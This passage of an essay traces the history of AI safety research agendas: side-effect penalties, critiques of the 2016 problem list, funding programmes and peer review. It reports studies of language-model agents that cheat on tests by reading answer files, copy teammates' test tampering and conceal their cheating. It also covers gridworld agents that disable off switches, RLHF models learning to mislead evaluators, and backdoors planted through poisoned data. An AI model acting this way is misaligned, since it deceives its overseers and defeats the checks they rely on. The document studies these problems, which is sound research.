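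penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for the real task. The scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. An action is costly if it changes what the agent could achieve, for better or for worse.

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable is meant to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty only on losses of capability would not discourage this.

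Surprisingly, randomly chosen auxiliary goals worked. Turner and colleagues normally drew 30 for each trial, but found that as few as five were enough. Breaking or jamming something affects so many possible goals that almost any small set of them is enough to detect the damage.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, each with a different incentive to misbehave, and ran an ablation that changed one design choice at a time. "Yes" means the agent got the best available outcome.

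| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Saves vase for good | Leaves passing pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, compared with starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
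| Same, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability fails two tests, but the last two rows suggest that auxiliary goals have little to do with the failures. It fails with the vase because of its comparison state, and with the off switch because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues drew the same conclusion and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if both choices were corrected. Without the ablation, a reader would probably have credited the wrong part of the method.

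The full version also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off switch. The weight λ matters as much as it did in 2016, because an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task.

In 2020 Turner and others applied the method to SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This addresses the weakness in how the earlier experimenters chose their weights, but someone still has to recognise bad outcomes when they happen.

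### Reward hacking in 2026

By 2026 commercial language models were reward hacking on ordinary tasks, so researchers no longer needed a simple boat game to study the behavior. The old games are still useful for seeing how it develops.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. GPT-5-mini went back and forth over a tile in the boat race, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps. Because the prompts didn't explain the task, some of this may have been confusion rather than exploitation. Telling the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, still less than half the 48 that the reasoning version scored without being told. Good scores could also be accidental, as when the reasoning model did well on the off-switch game because it mistook the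 interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Before training, these models were near the bottom on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the two larger ones, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, earned a visible reward of about 22 in the boat race but a hidden score near zero. The models found the exploit at once and never tried the alternative, so training only reinforced the exploit. A2C and Rainbow failed in much the same way in 2017.

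The broadest comparison of current commercial models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest share as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

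Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer in the testing system's files. A strict warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it.

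*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of agents, with about 20,000 agents in all. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always fails. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular ones. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Only an agent that cheats can pass the faulty test, so it works much like the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues suggested.

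When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference was caused by a single sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they received this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had nothing to copy and did not receive it.

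Once the team's shared record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but only on the first problem. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, a result the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

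About four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence about that model on that kind of task but weaker evidence about AI agents in general, especially since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

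### How well the 2016 description fits

The basic definition still applies. Vaid cites the 2016 paper for it, and a model that reads answers from the testing system is clearly an agent interfering with the system that scores it. The description fits less well in other ways.

Amodei and colleagues classed reward hacking as a fault in the objective, but Vaid's agents broke a rule they had been given in writing. One can still blame the objective, because the faulty test rewarded the wrong thing or because the models had learned in training to value passing tests. But a clearer instruction would not have been enough, and it was not enough in Kouremetis's study. The 2016 paper also dealt mainly with one system and its reward, and barely covered cheating that spreads from one agent to another.

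The boundary between the problems has also blurred. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but on the 2016 list it would be a negative side effect, like the broken vase.

The prediction that reward hacking would become more common is harder to judge. Examples are easier to find than they were in 2016, but the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests is also one of the most capable, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more reward hacking. Neither Gray Swan nor Vaid followed comparable models through tasks of increasing complexity, so their results can't show whether the prediction was right.

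### Raji and Dobbe's critique

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, both then at the AI Now Institute in New York, thought the list itself was at fault. They presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* at a workshop in 2020 and posted it on arXiv in 2024. For three of the five problems, they found a real case that seemed to fit and asked what had actually gone wrong.

For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, which companies test and improve on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. The case resembles the gridworld with the absent supervisor. But US investigators found that Uber managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards and "rarely did so". The investigators attributed the crash to an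 "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe also discussed a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the car at any time, so the car was safely interruptible in the gridworlds' terms. This did not prevent the crash, because the driver relied too much on the automation and was not ready to act.

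Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using subscribers' viewing records. Subscribers sued over their privacy, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have backed down without the threat of legal liability. One group was harmed for another group's gain, and Netflix could foresee the harm. They also included harms that happen before a system runs, such as poorly paid workers labelling disturbing images.

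Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, in which a Texas cancer centre invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of Watson's training, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, based on trials that included four lung cancer patients, Watson could not adjust to so few cases. The programme ended before any doctor used Watson to treat a patient.

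Raji and Dobbe concluded from these cases that researchers should study errors in everyday engineering, test their problem definitions against real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. They objected most to the assumption that a system is safe if it does what a well-meaning designer intended.

The 2016 paper deliberately set privacy aside, and the Netflix case does not meet its definition of an accident. This is a good defense against the criticism that the paper overlooked privacy, but not against the criticism that its definition was a poor choice. If a field calls itself AI safety and its best-known list covers only harms that designers didn't intend, other harms will get less attention.

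Some of the cases also seem a poor match for the problems they are paired with. Safe exploration concerns an agent that tries risky actions in order to learn from them, but the Uber car was not exploring when it hit a pedestrian. Its failure to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk looks more like distributional shift. Watson lacked suitable data, which is a different problem from scalable oversight, where judging a system's work takes too much time or money. Raji and Dobbe chose the cases to illustrate their argument, so they can't be used to estimate how often institutions rather than the technology are to blame.

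A third reply is that accidents have several causes, and that if the Uber car had recognised the pedestrian, nobody would have needed an attentive operator or a diligent manager. That is true, but engineers add supervision because they expect the software to fail sometimes. Uber's managers hardly used the means of supervision they already had, and no algorithm from the 2016 list would have changed that. Raji and Dobbe seem to be right on this point. Vaid's results even support them somewhat, since the same model behaved well or badly depending on how its team accepted work.

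In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticized the International AI Safety Report on grounds similar to the workshop paper's.

### The problem that got the fewest benchmarks

Scalable oversight was the least covered of the five problems in the benchmarks of this period. Leike and colleagues left it out because it was hard to specify as a gridworld, and said explicitly that they did not consider it unimportant. Safety Gym didn't cover it either. The 2016 paper's proposal, an agent that sees its reward on only a fraction of episodes, seems to have led to very little.

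The list can't explain this, since it presented all five problems as worth working on, and its proposed experiment on oversight was one of the most detailed. A lack of benchmarks can't fully explain it either. According to Leike and colleagues, OpenAI's Gym, a popular collection of test environments, already had a few oversight tasks that used a pole on a cart, as Amodei and colleagues had recommended.

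Work on oversight also went ahead without a benchmark. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others published a method for training agents on people's judgments of their behaviour, an early version of RLHF. It addresses the same problem, that good feedback is scarce and expensive. But because people have to give the feedback, researchers can't download the method and run it overnight as they can with a gridworld.

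Whether a problem could be scored seems to have mattered most. Safe exploration could be scored before the 2016 list existed, because mathematicians had worked out the theory of maximising reward under a cost limit by 1999. Safe exploration got the most durable benchmark, and papers such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still cite the list. Distributional shift was also an established subject, with a book published in 2009, and would probably have attracted as much work without the list.

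The evidence that the list of five problems influenced later research is strongest for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues cited it, as did Turner and colleagues, who also quoted its explanation of the problem at length. But MIRI had described the problem earlier, and work on it grew quickly only after the gridworlds provided a hidden score.

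## 2021 to 2022: Unsolved Problems in ML Safety and the workshop route

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 list, helped to revise it five years later in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, written with Nicholas Carlini of Google and Dan Hendrycks, then a graduate student at Berkeley. The four called it a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" and gave recent large models as one reason for the revision. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, had learned to do arithmetic without being explicitly trained to.

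### Twelve problems in four areas

| Area | Problems | Closest problems on the 2016 list |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events; adversarial attacks | Distributional shift |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies; getting models to represent accurately what they know; finding hidden functions | Part of distributional shift |
| Alignment | Learning human values; turning values into action; proxy gaming; clarifying values; unintended consequences | Reward hacking, side effects |
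| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity; better-informed decisions by institutions | None |

Hendrycks and colleagues called the last area "external safety" in the first version.

The areas correspond to different ways of reducing a risk. In a footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues treated risk as a product,

risk = prevalence of a hazard × exposure to it × harm it does,

and applied this to a wet floor. A fan dries the floor sooner, which they compared to systemic safety. A warning sign keeps people off it, like monitoring. Young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than the elderly, and robustness makes a system less vulnerable in the same way. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous.

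Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a floor is wet 10% of the time, half the people who pass a wet patch step on it, and 2% of those who step on it get hurt. Then one passer-by in 1,000 gets hurt. A fan that halves the drying time reduces this to one in 2,000. Adding a sign as well, so that only 10% of people step on the wet patch, reduces it to one in 10,000.

This is a good argument for working on several areas at once, but multiplying the factors is accurate only if they are independent. If the people who ignore the sign are also the ones who run, the sign prevents fewer injuries than the calculation suggests. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a model that deceives people to win their approval could also be good at hiding the deception from its monitors, in which case two layers of protection would fail together.

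### From motivation to research

The entry on backdoors illustrates the format. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model, often during training. A face recognition system with a backdoor might admit the right people to a building, but also admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker could plant the flaw by uploading a few doctored images to a website from which developers collect training data. Many products build on the same underlying model, so one compromised model could spread the flaw widely.

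Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves well until its input contains the trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed a contest in which some researchers plant backdoors and others look for them. A year later the ML Safety Newsletter announced a similar contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

In other entries they redirected research that was already under way. Most work on adversarial attacks assumed that an attacker could add a change δ to an image only if

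‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

which means that the change, by some standard measure of size, must be no larger than a small limit ε. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that real attackers have no such limit. Somebody uploading a pirated film can rotate the picture to get past a copyright detector, and malware doesn't need to look like any harmless program as long as the detector misses it. They suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated.

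"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also connected adversarial attacks to proxy gaming, its broader name for reward hacking. Suppose one neural network has learned to score how good an outcome is, and another chooses actions to get the highest score. The second network is rewarded for finding outcomes that the first scores too highly, much as an attacker looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. Research on fooling image classifiers can therefore help with a problem in alignment, though this is not obvious from the paper's headings.

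Some entries were much less developed. For value clarification, which means working out what people should want from AI, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested building a system that could do well in the philosophy olympiad. Hendrycks, posting on a forum as Dan H, acknowledged that honesty and proxy gaming were easier to work on than value clarification.

An appendix compares the twelve problems, giving each up to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection and cybersecurity score highest, with eight dots out of nine, and adversarial robustness scores lowest, with five, partly because so many people were already studying it. The scores give more guidance on priorities than the 2016 paper did, but Hendrycks and colleagues called them a rough sketch and didn't explain them individually. They defined neglectedness by how much a problem appears at leading conferences,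 which would have been easy to document, but they gave no counts.

### What changed from the 2016 list

Unsolved Problems in ML Safety kept distributional shift, reward hacking and side effects under new names, but safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had their own headings. It cited the Safety Gym paper as one of two sources for a remark about teaching systems to obey constraints. It touched briefly on oversight when it suggested that future systems might check statements that people can't verify in a reasonable time.

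"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also discussed attackers and malicious users throughout, whereas Amodei and colleagues had set deliberate misuse aside. It covered institutions too, which Raji and Dobbe had accused the earlier list of neglecting. For example, it blamed competitive pressure for unsafe design choices in Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy work "integral" to safe deployment, but they kept to technical projects because they expected most readers to be technical researchers, and none of their twelve problems seems likely to have made Uber's managers check on their operators.

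Unsolved Problems in ML Safety relies much more on existing benchmarks than the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who had to invent a toy environment with vases. Its entry on unintended consequences could cite later work by Turner and Krakovna, as well as SafeLife, and call for more complex environments. Its entry on rare events starts from three existing robustness benchmarks, two of them by Hendrycks and co-authors. Hendrycks clearly knew the subject well, though having worked on it, he was also likely to think it important.

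Amodei and colleagues had planned a cart-and-pole experiment in detail, including the algorithm to beat. Hendrycks and colleagues covered more than twice as many problems but described no experiment in comparable detail. This might leave newcomers unsure what to do next, though researchers who already used the benchmarks would know. Hendrycks called the paper "dense for newcomers" and said he was preparing a course to expand on it.

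### Written for machine learning researchers, but apparently not reviewed by them

In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He planned to attract them with "interesting problems" and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly leaves existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) implicit. Hendrycks wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce these risks, but he did not want to alienate readers.

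Hendrycks later co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which covers many of the same areas but focuses on existential risk. It explains that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems* would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. Leaving it out was probably good judgment about the audience, but it made the paper harder to assess, because some of the main reasons for including the problems were in another document.

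*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* went up on arXiv on 28 September 2021, and its authors revised it four times, the last in June 2022. They labelled it "Position Paper", although most of it is a list of problems. Hendrycks (2021) introduced it in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group that covers robustness, monitoring and alignment but not systemic safety.

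*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* seems never to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Its arXiv record gives no journal reference. The *AI Safety Research* page of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, lists it as "Conceptual Research" without a venue. ML Anthology, an index of conference and workshop papers, has 47 papers by Carlini but not this one. Two of the 47 are ICML position papers, from 2024 and 2025, so Carlini did publish such work at a conference once ICML had a track for it.

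No record of a submission has been found either. An ICLR rejection should have left a public record, but a rejection from NeurIPS or ICML might not have.

Like Amodei and colleagues, the authors collected comments privately, and they thanked 18 people for feedback. Hendrycks reported that well-informed readers often made opposite suggestions. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical. In response, the authors included most of the directions. Conference reviewers might have disagreed just as much, but they could have required the authors to justify keeping the disputed problems.

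### How workshops review papers

A workshop would have been the easiest way to get some peer review. Each workshop's organisers, rather than the conference, make most of the decisions about which papers to accept. In its guidance for 2022 proposals, NeurIPS asked organisers to list enough programme committee members to give every paper three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers. NeurIPS (2022) typically let each workshop advertise its own call for papers. Organisers could therefore decide what to ask for and pick reviewers who cared about the subject, which helps an unusual paper but makes the review less independent.

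Some workshops explicitly welcomed papers without experiments. The *Call for Papers* for a 2022 workshop on evaluation in machine learning allowed eight pages for technical papers and four for opinion papers, with double-blind review. To fit their agenda into four pages, Hendrycks and colleagues would have had to give each problem a third of a page or move most of them to an appendix.

Most of these workshops are non-archival, meaning acceptance doesn't count as formal publication. TSRML (2022), a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, put accepted papers on its website but let authors submit them to other workshops, conferences or journals whose rules allowed it. The main conferences generally refuse work that has already been published, but authors can present an early version at a non-archival workshop, improve it in response to comments and still send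 it to a main track.

Some of Carlini's papers appeared first at a workshop and then at a main conference. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and at ICLR in 2023, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* appeared at an ICML workshop in 2021 and at NeurIPS in 2022. Both are ordinary technical papers. An agenda paper could take the same route, but its workshop acceptance would not oblige main-track reviewers to excuse its lack of experiments. Raji and Dobbe presented their critique at a workshop and later posted it on arXiv, where workshop acceptance has since become a separate issue.

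### The NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop

*Unsolved Problems* helped shape the call for papers for the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, which gave it more influence than it could have had as a submission. The call invited papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and the organisers referred authors to *Unsolved Problems* for an overview. The paper needed very little adaptation because it listed open problems and suggested work on each, much as a call for papers does.

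The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. Entrants for the second half had to engage with existing arguments about those risks. The organisers thus paid researchers to write about a subject that Hendrycks and colleagues had kept mostly implicit a year before. They also rewarded the quality of an argument, which gets little separate credit in a main-track review.

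The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) treats the workshop as a way to bring machine learning professionals into AI safety, and estimates its benefit in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". On that view, attracting researchers may matter more than the papers.

### Grants, prizes and a course

Shared headings alone are weak evidence that a later programme borrowed from *Unsolved Problems*, because some of the headings were already in use. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) described an earlier workshop with three areas called specification, robustness and assurance. Shared wording is better evidence, and a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) shares a lot of wording with *Unsolved Problems*.

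NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. Its call for proposals begins almost exactly as the abstract of *Unsolved Problems* does, and the resemblance continues:

| Subject | *Unsolved Problems* | NSF call |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety matters now | Systems are "rapidly increasing in size" and in "high-stakes settings" | Systems "rapidly increase in size" and are in "high-stakes settings" |
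| What the field should go beyond | "accuracy, speed, and scalability" | "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
| What is wrong with normal testing | Developers test models "pointwise" | Developers evaluate models "pointwise" |
| Doing the wrong thing skilfully | "competent errors" | "competently achieving unintended objectives" |

This does not look like a coincidence. NSF and Open Philanthropy had also given Hendrycks fellowships, which makes a direct connection more plausible, though many students hold such fellowships. The Alignment Forum announcement, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, mentions "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential.

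But NSF did not adopt the four areas. Its call is mainly about robustness to extreme events and monitoring, and it excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, which is half of what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by robustness. NSF also wanted precise end-to-end safety guarantees, which are closer to traditional software verification than to anything in *Unsolved Problems*. The programme seems to have taken its case for safety research and some of its topics from the paper, but set its own requirements.

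The terms required every proposal to include a plan for validating its methods, and for grants above $800,000 the plan had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF would return proposals above that amount without review if they lacked such experiments. An agenda paper had helped to make the case for the funding, but a proposal to write another one could not have won a grant. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reported would go to 11 projects, including work on reinforcement learning.

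The Center for AI Safety's own programmes used the categories much more directly. With funding from Schmidt Sciences, its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for benchmarks that measure safety. The center's *$250K in Prizes* lists robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", a new name for systemic safety. It describes monitoring in the same words as the summary table in *Unsolved Problems*, and alignment in nearly the same words.

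The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly a hundred submissions and eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

An earlier competition from the same organisation, the Center for AI Safety, accepted benchmark ideas as well as full research papers. It offered $50,000 to $100,000 for either, in the same four categories, and up to $500,000 in total. According to a reply under the announcement, the competition was cancelled, apparently because its funding was cut. It would have shown whether good benchmark ideas could win prizes before anyone had built the benchmarks.

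The course that Hendrycks promised became the ML Safety course, which the ML Safety Newsletter recommended to people who wanted to learn about the workshop's four areas. The course and SafeBench clearly took their categories from the paper, but both came from Hendrycks or his organisation, so they show only that he kept using his classification. The nearly one hundred entries show that other researchers were willing to work within it when there was a prize. None of this is evidence that other organisations independently found it the best way to divide the field.

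### The four areas in 2025 and 2026

Later agendas cover most of the same problems but arrange them differently. Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after an international conference in Singapore that April. It divides the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems through monitoring and intervention.

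The Singapore Consensus clearly covers monitoring, and much of robustness and alignment falls under its development area. The biggest change is that risk assessment now has its own area. In 2021, Unsolved Problems in ML Safety included screening models for dangerous capabilities as only part of its entry on hidden functions. The control area of the Singapore Consensus also includes making society more resilient, which overlaps with systemic safety. Both papers recommend several layers of protection, but this is standard in safety engineering, so it doesn't show that one borrowed from the other.

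The Alignment Project, an international funding programme that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, focuses on just one of the four areas, alignment. It began with more than £15 million and had raised £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. The institute defines an aligned system as one that does what people intend without harmful side effects and that people can still oversee and control. This definition includes side effects, as alignment did in 2021, and again gives oversight the prominence it had in 2016.

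## 2022 to 2025: Peer review of papers without experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* both became well known without any recorded peer review. Several later agenda papers were peer reviewed, and the clearest cases come from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in March 2022 (TMLR, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues were still revising *Unsolved Problems* that June and could have submitted it there, but apparently didn't.

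### How TMLR reviews a paper

Authors submitting to TMLR upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews, and suggest an action editor, the researcher who runs the review and makes the decision. Under the journal's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the editor can reject a paper immediately if it is out of scope, of poor quality or unlikely to meet the journal's criteria. Otherwise the paper becomes public, still without its authors' names, and the editor recruits at least three reviewers. The reviewers have two weeks to write their reviews, or four if the main text is longer than 12 pages.

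TMLR reviewers can't see each other's reviews until all are in, and these first reviews contain no score or recommendation. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this helps reviewers keep an open mind during the discussion that follows. The discussion lasts two to four weeks, and the authors can revise the paper as often as they like. Reviewers must wait at least two weeks before recommending a decision to the editor, who then accepts the paper, accepts it on condition of minor changes, or rejects it. A paper of up to 12 pages generally gets its decision about nine weeks after submission.

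The delay before anyone recommends a decision probably helps papers without experiments. A reviewer who initially thinks a paper needs experiments hasn't yet voted against it, and the authors have time to answer the objection without adding any.

### Evidence and interest

TMLR's decision depends on two questions. The more important one, according to its *Acceptance Criteria*, is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should generally assume that somebody would be. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", whereas conference reviewers care a great deal about significance and novelty. This wording is from 2026, but TMLR gave its editors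 nearly the same two questions in 2024.

An agenda paper also has to be within the journal's scope. TMLR's list of suitable submissions includes new algorithms, theoretical studies, formal definitions of new learning tasks and replications, but not sets of open problems. The closest entry is for surveys that draw new connections, highlight trends and "suggest new problems in an area". TMLR's FAQ joins these aims with "and/or", so a paper might qualify mainly on its open problems, but it would still have to be a survey. The 2016 paper would probably have qualified because it reviews earlier work at length, but a bare list of problems would not.

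TMLR acknowledges that reviewers will often ask for more experiments when they find a gap between a paper's claims and its evidence, but says authors can instead "adjust (reduce) their claims".

Suppose a draft states that human feedback can never make advanced AI systems safe, and a reviewer objects that nobody has shown this. The authors can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, but they can write instead that human feedback has failed in several documented ways and that no known remedy fully prevents these failures. The weaker claim still gives readers the same problem to work on. Weakening a claim usually does more harm to a paper about a method. If a new method turns out to be no better than the old one, TMLR could still publish the result, but most people would have little reason to use the method.

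TMLR's policies do, however, rule out papers with bold statements "unsupported by empirical or rigorous evidence". "Rigorous" clearly covers proofs, but the policies don't specify whether it also covers careful arguments in prose, which is what most agenda papers contain. The evidence doesn't have to be new, so a survey can support its claims with experiments that other people ran.

### What the RLHF paper contains

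Casper and colleagues released *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* as a preprint in July 2023, and TMLR published it the same year. The paper has 32 authors and, according to its announcement on the Alignment Forum, surveys more than 250 papers.

In RLHF, people first judge a model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. Finally, they train the original model, which Casper and colleagues call the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is popular because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in code.

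Casper and colleagues sorted the problems by step and added a group for problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. A developer who suspects the evaluators can therefore go straight to the problems with feedback, and one whose reward model predicts the evaluators' judgments well can look at what happens when the policy is trained to maximize its scores.

Many of the problems with feedback involve the people who give it. OpenAI had reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, which is not representative of users. A malicious evaluator could also plant a backdoor by choosing the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appeared in the conversation. Casper and colleagues labelled both problems tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them.

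"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" labels several limitations fundamental. Two of them are that people judge difficult work badly and that people can be misled. Both come under scalable oversight, a term the paper took from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016).

### Can better feedback stop a model from misleading people?

The argument that models will learn to mislead people starts from the premise that the reward model learns what evaluators approve of, which is not always what is good. If evaluators sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, the reward model will learn that preference, and the policy will learn to satisfy it.

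An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A common way to train a reward model on comparisons assumes that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Suppose that evaluators prefer the confident wrong answer 73% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the wrong answer about 1 point higher than the right one. It has made no mistake, because it describes the evaluators accurately. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same people would only make the 1 point more certain.

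Next, the developers train the policy to earn a high average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Casper and colleagues include a term of this kind in their description of RLHF. With a standard version of the penalty, and a weight β that sets its strength, the best policy satisfies

new odds of the wrong answer = original odds × e^(gap in score / β).

If the original model gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25, where the penalty is weaker. The evaluators preferred the wrong answer in about three quarters of comparisons, so the trained model can give it more often than they preferred it.

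This calculation supports one of the paper's boldest claims, that RLHF will actively encourage misleading behaviour when people "can be tricked into mistakenly providing positive feedback". A reviewer could reasonably ask for support, but a few lines of algebra would be enough because the claim is conditional. Finding out how often real evaluators are fooled, and by how much, would require an experiment.

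The word "fundamental" is the weak point. If the evaluators receive an answer key and then prefer the wrong answer only 27% of the time, the gap in score becomes −1, and at β = 0.5 the trained model gives the wrong answer only 1.5% of the time. This is still RLHF, so better feedback largely solves the problem for questions that somebody can check. The limitation is much more serious for questions that nobody can check reliably, so it depends heavily on the other limitation, that people judge difficult work badly.

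Casper and colleagues had evidence for that too. Besides the study of summaries in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors, they cited one in which people missed security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. Both studies are about tasks that experts can check with enough effort, so drawing a conclusion about systems more capable than any person requires extrapolation.

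Casper and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to separate tractable problems from fundamental ones. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Casper and colleagues classed this as a tractable problem, that evaluators can't see everything. But the hand was also exploiting the difference between doing well and looking good, as a model does when it gives a confident wrong answer. The robot hand is easier to fix because somebody can add a second camera.

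Whether the limitation is tractable or fundamental also depends on what counts as RLHF. If an AI assistant checks each answer and tells the evaluator what it found, the method is arguably still RLHF by the paper's definition, because people still give the feedback and the other two steps haven't changed. In that case, a good enough assistant would make the limitation tractable. A reader who considers this a new method could still call the limitation fundamental, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

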